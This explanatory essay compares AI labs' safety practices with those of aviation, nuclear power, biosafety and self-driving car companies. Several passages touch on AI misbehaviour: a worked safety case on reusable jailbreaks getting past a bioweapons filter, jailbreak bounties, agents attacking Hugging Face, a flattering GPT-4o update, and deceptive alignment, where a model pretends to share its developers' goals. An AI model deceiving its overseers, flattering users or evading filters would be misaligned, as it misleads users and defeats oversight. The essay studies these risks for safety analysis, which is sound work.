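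According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson was not a programmer but led the team that learned from the engineers what a model did and what its risks were, then explained this to outsiders. He would probably have met any former nuclear or aviation engineers who played an important part in launches. He was less likely to meet those who worked on data centres or hardware, and he did not claim to have checked the staff records. His statement is therefore better evidence that former nuclear and aviation engineers had little influence on launches than that OpenAI employed none.

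People who resign in public are not a representative sample of employees, and they may hold shares or grievances that affect what they write. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, according to Wallstreetcn. But Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July after almost nine years, called Robinson sober and free of ideology. He also agreed with Robinson's central criticism, that safety practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents.

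Secrecy makes such testimony harder to check. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in 2024 saying confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they offered few details and compared them with the idealistic workers Meta, Google and Twitter had earlier hired to build safeguards into their products.

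French-Owen's account is useful because he had no complaint to justify. He enjoyed the sprints that Robinson considered dangerous, yet both described a company that hurried from one launch to the next. Because they drew opposite conclusions, their shared description is stronger evidence than either one's opinion of the company.

Some people with relevant experience have worked with OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on nuclear plants, published a hazard analysis of the original Codex model with several OpenAI employees in 2022. This does not contradict Robinson, who arrived the following year. His list also omits cars. Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's Autopilot AI team for five years before he returned to OpenAI in 2023, and David Lau, a vice president of software engineering at Tesla, joined in 2025. But Tesla had brought the habits of web software development to cars, and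 NHTSA called it an outlier in the car industry.

SpaceX owns AI companies and employs engineers who send astronauts into orbit. Sharing an owner with those engineers does not by itself give an AI lab their habits, because the engineers may have no influence on how the lab tests its chatbots.

More hires from aviation or nuclear power would bring knowledge the labs seem to lack, but the insurance study suggests they would also bring routines that don't fit. An engineer used to writing requirements before designing anything would struggle with a model whose abilities nobody knows until after training. The new hires would also need the authority to stop a launch. NASA employed thousands of engineers with the background Robinson looked for. When some of them asked for better images of *Columbia*'s damaged wing while the shuttle was still in orbit, their managers refused.

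## Which safety practices did AI labs borrow, and what did they leave behind?

AI labs have borrowed safety practices from computer security, biology, academic machine learning, content moderation and safety engineering. They usually adopted the parts that a team can carry out by itself, but not review by outsiders who could reject the result.

### Red teams and bounties from computer security

Red teaming goes back to Cold War military exercises in which American officers played the Soviet side. By the early 1970s, "tiger teams" were breaking into the US Air Force's computers to expose weaknesses. In a modern security exercise, a red team attacks an organisation to test whether its staff notice and how they respond.

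AI labs attack the model instead, and they find plenty of faults. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. But attacking the model doesn't test the people supervising it. Months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have run a traditional exercise to find out whether staff would act on an alarm.

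Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, became well known after Netscape offered them for its web browser in 1995. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists them among the ways AI developers now identify risks. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they couldn't pressure the company by threatening to publish, as outsiders can under coordinated disclosure. OpenAI had a decent reason for secrecy, since a jailbreak is harder to fix than an ordinary bug, and a slightly reworded version may still work after a fix.

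### Safety levels from biology

Biosafety levels set the precautions a laboratory takes when handling an organism. They range from Level 1, for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, to Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola. Researchers handle Level 4 viruses in sealed laboratories, often wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

Anthropic said in September 2023 that it had modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on this system. As a model's capabilities become more dangerous, the company must protect its weights better and do more to prevent misuse. Anthropic credited the idea of such policies to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR.

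U.S. laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and allow inspections. Institutions that receive federal money for research on genetically engineered organisms must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. Many other laboratories can treat biosafety levels as guidance, so biology is a less strict model than it sounds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, but there was no inspector to enforce it. Anthropic could therefore drop the promise because of its competitors, whereas a laboratory without the right facilities can't get permission to grow Ebola by arguing that a careless rival might grow it anyway.

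### Tests and documents from academic research

Academic researchers have long used benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. In the late 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA paid for research on speech recognition, and a government standards body scored the competing systems. AI labs kept the shared tests but generally run them on their own models and announce the scores themselves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such tests measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk it poses.

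System cards grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. They wanted a short document stating what a model was for, which uses to avoid, and how well it worked for different groups of people. System cards are much longer and describe dangers the original proposal did not consider. But they can't state a single intended use for a general-purpose model, because it has none. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

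Gebru had also proposed datasheets for training data, modelled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. Labs were less keen on these. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had assembled its training data, citing competition and safety.

### Rules and filters from content moderation

Labs' usage policies resemble the rules of a social network. A lab lists what customers may not do, trains classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to spot violations, and closes the accounts of people who persist. But a lab can block an answer before anyone sees it, whereas social networks often remove a post after people have read it.

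AI labs have started to measure how common a problem is, as content moderators do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that came to more than a million people a week.

Labs do not appear to have copied Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts. The board's powers are limited, but Meta can't simply ignore a ruling it dislikes.

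### How a safety case works

Safety cases require more of a company than any of these practices, because the company has to argue that its product is safe. It makes a claim, explains why the claim should be true, supports each step of the reasoning with evidence, and answers the best objections it can find.

Suppose a lab wants to show that its model won't help people make biological weapons. Part of its safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

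| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | People without specialist training cannot get substantial help in making a biological weapon |
| Context | They use the lab's own service, with its safeguards on, until the next major update |
| Argument | They would need about 20 dangerous answers, but a filter blocks nearly all such requests, and the lab closes an account after five blocked requests |
| Evidence | In tests, the filter missed 10 of 5,000 dangerous requests |
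| Rebuttal | A wording that gets past the filter once may work every time |

The filter misses 0.2% of dangerous requests, so an attacker who could keep trying would need about 10,000 attempts to get 20 answers. Closing accounts at the fifth blocked request makes this much harder, because each account would yield about 0.01 dangerous answers on average and the attacker would need roughly 2,000 accounts.

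The rebuttal could invalidate this calculation, which assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who found a reusable jailbreak could get all 20 answers from one account without being blocked. The lab would have to check whether the ten failures had anything in common and pay skilled testers to spend weeks looking for a reusable jailbreak. It might also add a separate monitor that reviews whole conversations. If the lab still couldn't answer the rebuttal, it would have to make a weaker claim or hold the model back.

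Writing out the argument exposes this kind of assumption. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases that supports the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. A reader can see the test results but not why they should justify the claim.

### What surrounds a safety case elsewhere

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Under regulations introduced in 1992, a company cannot operate an offshore installation in British waters until the regulator accepts its safety case. The company must revise the case whenever it makes major changes, until it has dismantled the installation.

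Safety cases are also common in defence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had one written in a standard notation for safety arguments, according to a study that Feakins and colleagues cite. But a safety case is reliable only if capable people challenge it. In 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after contractors completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

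Feakins and colleagues compared this tradition with safety cases for frontier AI proposed by labs, nonprofits and the UK government. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to write the case when a model is ready for release. Work on a conventional safety case starts during design, when it can still change the product. An AI lab could, for instance, remove information about weapons from the training data, or consider before building a new kind of model whether its reasoning would be harder to monitor.

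Feakins and colleagues also question which harms the proposals cover. One influential proposal considers only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only if it could do that much harm. A flattering chatbot that harmed people one at a time could fall outside that scope.

Most of the work they criticise consists of early sketches, and a lab's confidential safety case may be more thorough. Their own example is also a sketch. It starts from the claim that a model will not lead to a catastrophe, then examines weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. It lists controls for each danger during development, at release and afterwards. The structure is sound, but much of the supporting evidence comes from general research, so nobody has yet shown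 that the method would work for a particular frontier model.

### A real hazard analysis at OpenAI

OpenAI borrowed more thoroughly at least once, when it was preparing in 2021 to offer Codex, a model that writes code, to outside developers. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had worked on nuclear plants, led the hazard analysis with Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how they adapted the US military's standard method.

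The team had to change the usual order and test Codex first, because nobody yet knew what it could do. It could usually keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. The team used results like this to judge which accidents were plausible.

It then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together, the ratings determined what OpenAI should do:

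| Ratings | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Senior managers accept or reject the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after managers have reviewed it |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

In one example, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a subtle bug, and Codex adds more faulty code. The team rated this 2B, which meant work should stop. It expected measures such as scanning the code for security flaws to lower the rating to 2C, which would leave the decision to senior managers. Khlaaf and colleagues don't say whether a rating ever stopped work at OpenAI.

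Some of the judgements are hard to follow. The team rated the danger of someone using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable. It expected request limits and other measures to change this to 3E, which is less severe but equally likely. Request limits would not reduce the harm a weapon could do, though they might make an attack less likely.

The list of possible harms remains more relevant. It covered language models generally and included "encouraging suicide in a therapy setting", "feeding addictive behaviors" and affirming a user's violent thoughts. OpenAI's researchers had therefore listed much of what could go wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update nearly three years before the company released it.

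OpenAI's original paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), summarized the model's hazards to "encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in major projects. The norm did not take hold, at least in public. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that frontier AI companies described no structured method of hazard analysis in detail. Mylius applied STPA, a technique that Leveson developed after investigating the Therac-25, to a published AI safety case and concluded that it could find causes of accidents that less structured methods might miss.

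OpenAI appears not to have published another analysis as detailed as the one for Codex. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has separate sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. It covers manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) said it wrote the framework to explain how its practices align with new laws, including California's. But the framework sets out a company-wide procedure rather than analysing a particular product, as the Codex team did.

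### Familiar words without the thresholds

Khlaaf later became one of the labs' sharpest critics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the terms of safety engineering but discard its standards. The paper is mainly about military AI, but most of its argument also applies to civilian products.

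Khlaaf and Myers West cite, as one example, Google DeepMind's description of a safety target "set based on a safety case". In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the company then uses a safety case to show that its product meets that limit. A company that derives the target from its own safety case decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that nobody can show a model to be safe in general. American regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and no certificate covers every kind of vehicle.

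Older industries have numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), labs' safety frameworks typically contain no such explicit numbers.

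Khlaaf repeated the charge in June 2026 on Computer Says Maybe's podcast *Computer Says Kill*, whose producers called the industry's tests "sham 'safety benchmarks'". That description goes too far, because the tests that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market found behaviour that could have harmed users.

The labs also have a good reply to the demand for numbers. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of flight records that regulators have. Models can also develop abilities nobody planned, which Anthropic compared to each new car having "some chance of spontaneously sprouting a new (and dangerous) power". A number invented to satisfy a rule could be worse than none, as AECL's unjustified estimate for the Therac-25 showed. Even the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, sets no failure rate for software.

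This reply explains why labs lack numerical limits, but not why they set the other limits themselves. The Codex team also had little data, but it wrote down in advance which ratings would mean stopping. Labs often ask instead how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, which may include their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each lab accepts a small increase over the last model, the total risk can keep rising without any release looking unreasonable. A fixed limit, even one in words, would prevent this, especially if the lab couldn't change it without an outsider's agreement.

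### Who carries practices from one lab to another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats, which matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

The American nuclear industry has a stronger association than the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't inspect or rate its members. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. A bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, so managers take it seriously.

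Governments have also spread safety practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models under voluntary agreements with the labs. The UK institute made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024 and has since published templates for them, but it can't block a model the way Britain's offshore regulator can block an oil platform.

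Standards bodies move more slowly, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards address systems built for narrow purposes. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, and Anthropic was certified under it in 2025. An outside assessor checked the company's management processes, but the certification is weak evidence of whether a particular Claude model is safe.

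In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of outside audits. Brundage had worked on the Codex hazard analysis at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, an auditing research institute. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for levels 3 and 4 don't exist yet.

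Level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading labs. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that level, because the investigators depended on OpenAI for data and agreed not to assess its safeguards.

Auditors who depend on a lab for money have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between labs and auditing firms, and research into other ways of paying for audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed. This new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

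They would also let an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, because a lab may alter a model within days of an inspection. This resembles the duty to keep a safety case up to date. Auditors would check a lab against the law, industry practice and the lab's own policies. But an auditor can do little to check a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk unless someone has decided how much is sufficient.

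## Is it culture, law or competition that makes the difference?

AI labs rarely let an outsider reject their safety work. Engineers who trained at web companies might refuse out of habit. But a company with no web background might also refuse, because the law seldom requires labs to give outsiders this power, and a lab that did so when its rivals didn't could fall behind. The fairest way to separate culture from law and competition is to compare companies that face the same rules and the same market. Self-driving car developers come close to this, because several technology companies entered the car business within a few years of each other and tested in the same states.

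### Uber's crash in Tempe

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor had promised light regulation. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

The car, a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It could have stopped in 2.1 seconds under full braking. According to the NTSB's full report, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could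 not calculate that she was moving into the car's path.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though a slower impact might have been less harmful. After that second, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

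Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB blamed her, and also blamed Uber for failing to plan for such inattention, since decades of research show that people are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference and, about five months before the crash, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

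Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience managing safety. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* attributes the division's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency to its "inadequate safety culture."

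The Board also blamed Arizona's transportation department for insufficient oversight. State agencies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. NHTSA had published guidance and invited companies to send in assessments of their own safety. Sixteen had done so by late 2019, when 62 companies held permits to test in California. Weak law therefore contributed to the crash, but Uber had gone to Arizona partly because the law was weak there.

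Competition probably mattered too. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars needed human help far more often than those of Waymo, its main rival, and that Uber's engineers were preparing a demonstration for a new chief executive. But competition doesn't explain well why Uber failed to watch its own recordings, since checking a sample would have cost very little and caused no delay.

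Uber resumed testing nine months later with two operators per car, Volvo's braking switched on and a camera that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. It also created an independent safety department and hired someone from aviation to run part of it. In Uber's own simulation, the software it had that September recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. No new federal rule had required any of these changes. Uber's response shows that a company can change its habits quickly, but it followed a death, a suspension by Arizona and a lot of bad publicity, so it isn't evidence that a company would change unprompted.

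### Cruise and its regulators

Cruise began as a start-up in 2013. One of its founders, Kyle Vogt, had helped found the video-streaming site Twitch. Y Combinator, which Sam Altman later ran, gave Cruise early funding. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, so the company had a web background but was owned by a carmaker.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi then drove forward 20 feet with her underneath, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and Cruise had designed it to pull over after a minor collision, which would have been sensible if the car had only been scraped.

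Cruise's employees met regulators the next day. They tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor connection sometimes stopped officials from seeing it. Cruise acknowledged in its summary of the later investigation that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Its early public statements also left it out.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm interviewed 88 employees and reviewed 200,000 documents, according to SFist (2024). It found no intention to deceive but criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. It said that senior staff seemed not to appreciate "how a regulated business should interact with its regulators" (quoted in EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*).

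This is better evidence of an inherited habit than anything in the car's software. A web company normally decides for itself what to tell outsiders about a failure, and Cruise's staff seem to have treated a duty to inform regulators as a public relations problem. Shladover, the transport engineer, blamed Silicon Valley's culture in his Scientific American article. He noted that Cruise, unlike the other leading robotaxi developers, had no chief safety officer and no effective system for managing safety.

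But General Motors had owned Cruise for seven years by then, and had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that both companies were Quinn Emanuel's clients and that the firm's report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the carmaker urged caution or pressed Cruise to expand faster.

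Cruise's fines were small, and losing its California permit hurt it far more. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered California's utilities regulator $75,000 when it faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million. It eventually paid $112,500. In 2024, it also paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. After losing the permit, Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

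### What Waymo shows

Waymo, which began in 2009 as a project inside Google, has at least as strong a web background as Uber or Cruise. Uber hired one of the project's early leaders, Anthony Levandowski. Waymo was testing in Arizona when Uber's car killed Herzberg, and carrying passengers in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permit. If a web background or the local rules decided the outcome, Waymo should have run into similar trouble.

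Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, made different choices from Uber early on. Around 2013, Google let employees try a car that drove itself on motorways while they supervised. Cameras showed some of them playing with their phones or falling asleep, so Google dropped the idea of a customer car that relied on a human backup. Uber later depended on the same kind of supervision. The Google project also hired Ron Medford, a former deputy head of NHTSA, as its safety director and John Krafcik, who had run Hyundai's American business, as its chief executive. In 2019, Deborah Hersman, a former head of the NTSB, became Waymo's chief safety officer.

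Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready and has published its methods. It also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Other robotaxi companies disclose that distance only in part or not at all.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. They calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same cities, with the same types of vehicle and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest difference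 was at intersections, where injury-causing collisions with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (about three instead of 58). The 82% figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without it, the reduction is still about 74%.

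A company's study of its own product needs an outside check. For the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read Waymo's descriptions of its crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

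Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage was only 35% in San Francisco and that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, though on a small sample. The institute compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use most, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Neither method supports firm conclusions about deaths yet, because American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so even 271 million miles would normally produce only three or four.

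Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo has recently had the most trouble. In June 2026, it recalled more than 3,800 cars that might drive into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis That Might Drive Onto Closed Freeways*). Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars again entered closed lanes, in 11 incidents that injured no one. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city. It was the second time that year it had halted them in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

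At the end of November, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars twice on one day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall was for the closed lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them. Waymo had no final repair for the second problem yet.

The earlier school bus recall followed a similar pattern. Waymo believed that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district then reported five more violations that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo evidently still learns partly by releasing software and correcting it, as a web company does.

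Waymo acts differently from most web companies before a repair is ready. In April 2026, after finding that its cars might drive onto flooded roads, it restricted where they could go in bad weather. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, according to the filing published by NHTSA (2026). The restrictions reduced the danger while engineers worked on a permanent fix, and the recall put the fault on public record.

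Waymo's record shows that a company with web origins can be careful. Culture may still matter, because Waymo brought in people from the car industry and its regulators, and may have succeeded because they changed its habits. Money and competition may also explain its record. Alphabet could pay for years of testing without much revenue, and a company ahead of its rivals has less need to hurry. Uber was behind, and Cruise had ambitious targets to meet. Comparing the three companies suggests that law was not the main reason for Waymo's better record, but it doesn't separate the effects of culture from those of competition.

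### When companies with a safety tradition fail

The right engineering tradition is not enough on its own. General Motors had one and still recalled its faulty ignition switches a decade late. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags.

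Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, published his account in 2014. The engineer responsible had approved the switch in 2002 although it didn't meet the specification. When drivers complained that their cars were stalling, other engineers classified the problem as an inconvenience because they didn't realise that the airbags also lost power. In 2005, the company rejected a fix partly because of its cost. The next year, the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared newer and older cars couldn't see why the newer ones were safer.

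A Wisconsin state trooper had linked the switch to the airbag failures by 2007, and his report was in the company's files. NHTSA considered investigating that year but decided against it. In 2013, an engineer working for a dead driver's family took several switches apart and found the hidden change. General Motors began its recall in February 2014. By then, the switch had contributed to most of the 124 deaths for which the company later paid compensation.

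The five-day deadline for reporting defects did not help, because it starts only when the company decides that a defect affects safety, and General Motors often avoided deciding. Employees told Valukas about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out. Financial trouble may have made this worse, since the company was losing billions of dollars and went bankrupt in 2009. Valukas found constant pressure to cut costs but no evidence that anyone had knowingly traded lives for savings. His law firm had worked for General Motors before, so his inquiry had the same weakness as Cruise's.

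Boeing had a longer safety tradition and a stricter regulator. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this system. The company argued to regulators that a similar system already worked well on a military tanker, but the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing did not tell airline pilots about the differences, and at first it did not tell them that the new system existed. AECL had also trusted old code in a new machine, with similar results.

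The competition came from Airbus, which had launched a more fuel-efficient rival in 2010. Boeing updated the 737 as the MAX instead of designing a new aircraft, and wanted to assure airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It promised one airline $1 million off each plane if its pilots did need the training. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

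These cases suggest that a safety tradition needs people who keep enforcing it. The law can help, but it was not enough at General Motors, which had a legal duty to report, or at Boeing, which needed a certificate. Both companies got around the purpose of the rules because their regulators depended on them to recognise or describe the danger.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a rare case of AI products inside an established safety system. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (about 6%), in 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

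Recalled devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their records, had more recalls on average than those with it. Most AI devices reach the market by the route the Therac-25 took, which usually doesn't require clinical tests. Many companies in a cautious industry therefore seem to have done only what the law required, as the legal explanation predicts.

Competition may have contributed as well. Companies listed on the stock market made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, and Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch early. But large companies also sell more devices, so more users can notice a fault. The study can't show that clinical tests prevented recalls either, because a manufacturer that chooses to run optional tests may be more careful in other ways. An early recall can also mean that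 a company was watching its product closely, while a company with no recalls may have left a known fault in place, as General Motors did with its ignition switch until 2014.

### Does a better safety culture prevent accidents?

Researchers usually study safety culture by using questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is employees' shared sense of how much the organisation really values safety. They might ask whether managers would stop a job that looked dangerous. They can then compare the answers with injury records across many workplaces.

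Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled such studies in 2010 and found that workplaces with a better safety climate later had fewer injuries. The correlation was about −0.24, which means that climate statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries (the square of the correlation). The effect is modest, but it could still matter to a large employer with many accidents.

The relationship was slightly stronger in the other direction, with past injuries predicting a worse safety climate at a correlation of about −0.29. People who have just seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's commitment to safety, so a single survey can make bad culture look like the cause of accidents when it is partly the result. Sharon Clarke's 2006 review separated studies by timing, and the link between climate and accidents held up consistently only in those that measured climate first and counted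 accidents afterwards. Reverse causation is therefore an incomplete explanation, but a third factor, such as old equipment or a tight budget, could still produce both a poor climate and more injuries.

Most of these studies also count injuries to employees, which may be a poor guide to rare disasters or harm to customers. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken that record for evidence that the plant itself was safe. An AI lab's chatbot is unlikely to injure the lab's employees, so researchers would have to compare a survey of their safety climate with another measure, such as how often they act on alarms.

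### How to tell the explanations apart at AI labs

At AI labs, culture, law and competition all favour quick releases. Roughly a fifth of OpenAI's staff in 2025 had once worked at Meta, few laws let an outsider stop a launch, and former employees describe sprinting from one launch to the next. Another hurried release would therefore fit all three explanations equally well. More useful evidence would come from situations in which they predict different things:

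| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Labs or teams with different backgrounds take different precautions under the same law and the same pressure | Practices stay the same after the staff or leaders change |
| Law | Practices change when a legal duty takes effect, but only for the companies and incidents it covers | Labs behave the same way where no duty applies |
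| Competition | Testing gets shorter when a rival catches up and longer when a lab is well ahead | Labs skip precautions that would cost them no time or money |

Researchers can test the influence of law from January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's usual one. If labs start investigating alarms faster that month, the deadline is a likely reason, but researchers would need access to the confidential reports to find out. They could study competition with public information, by comparing how long labs test their models before release when a rival has just launched a better one with how long they test at other times, although newer models may need more testing anyway.

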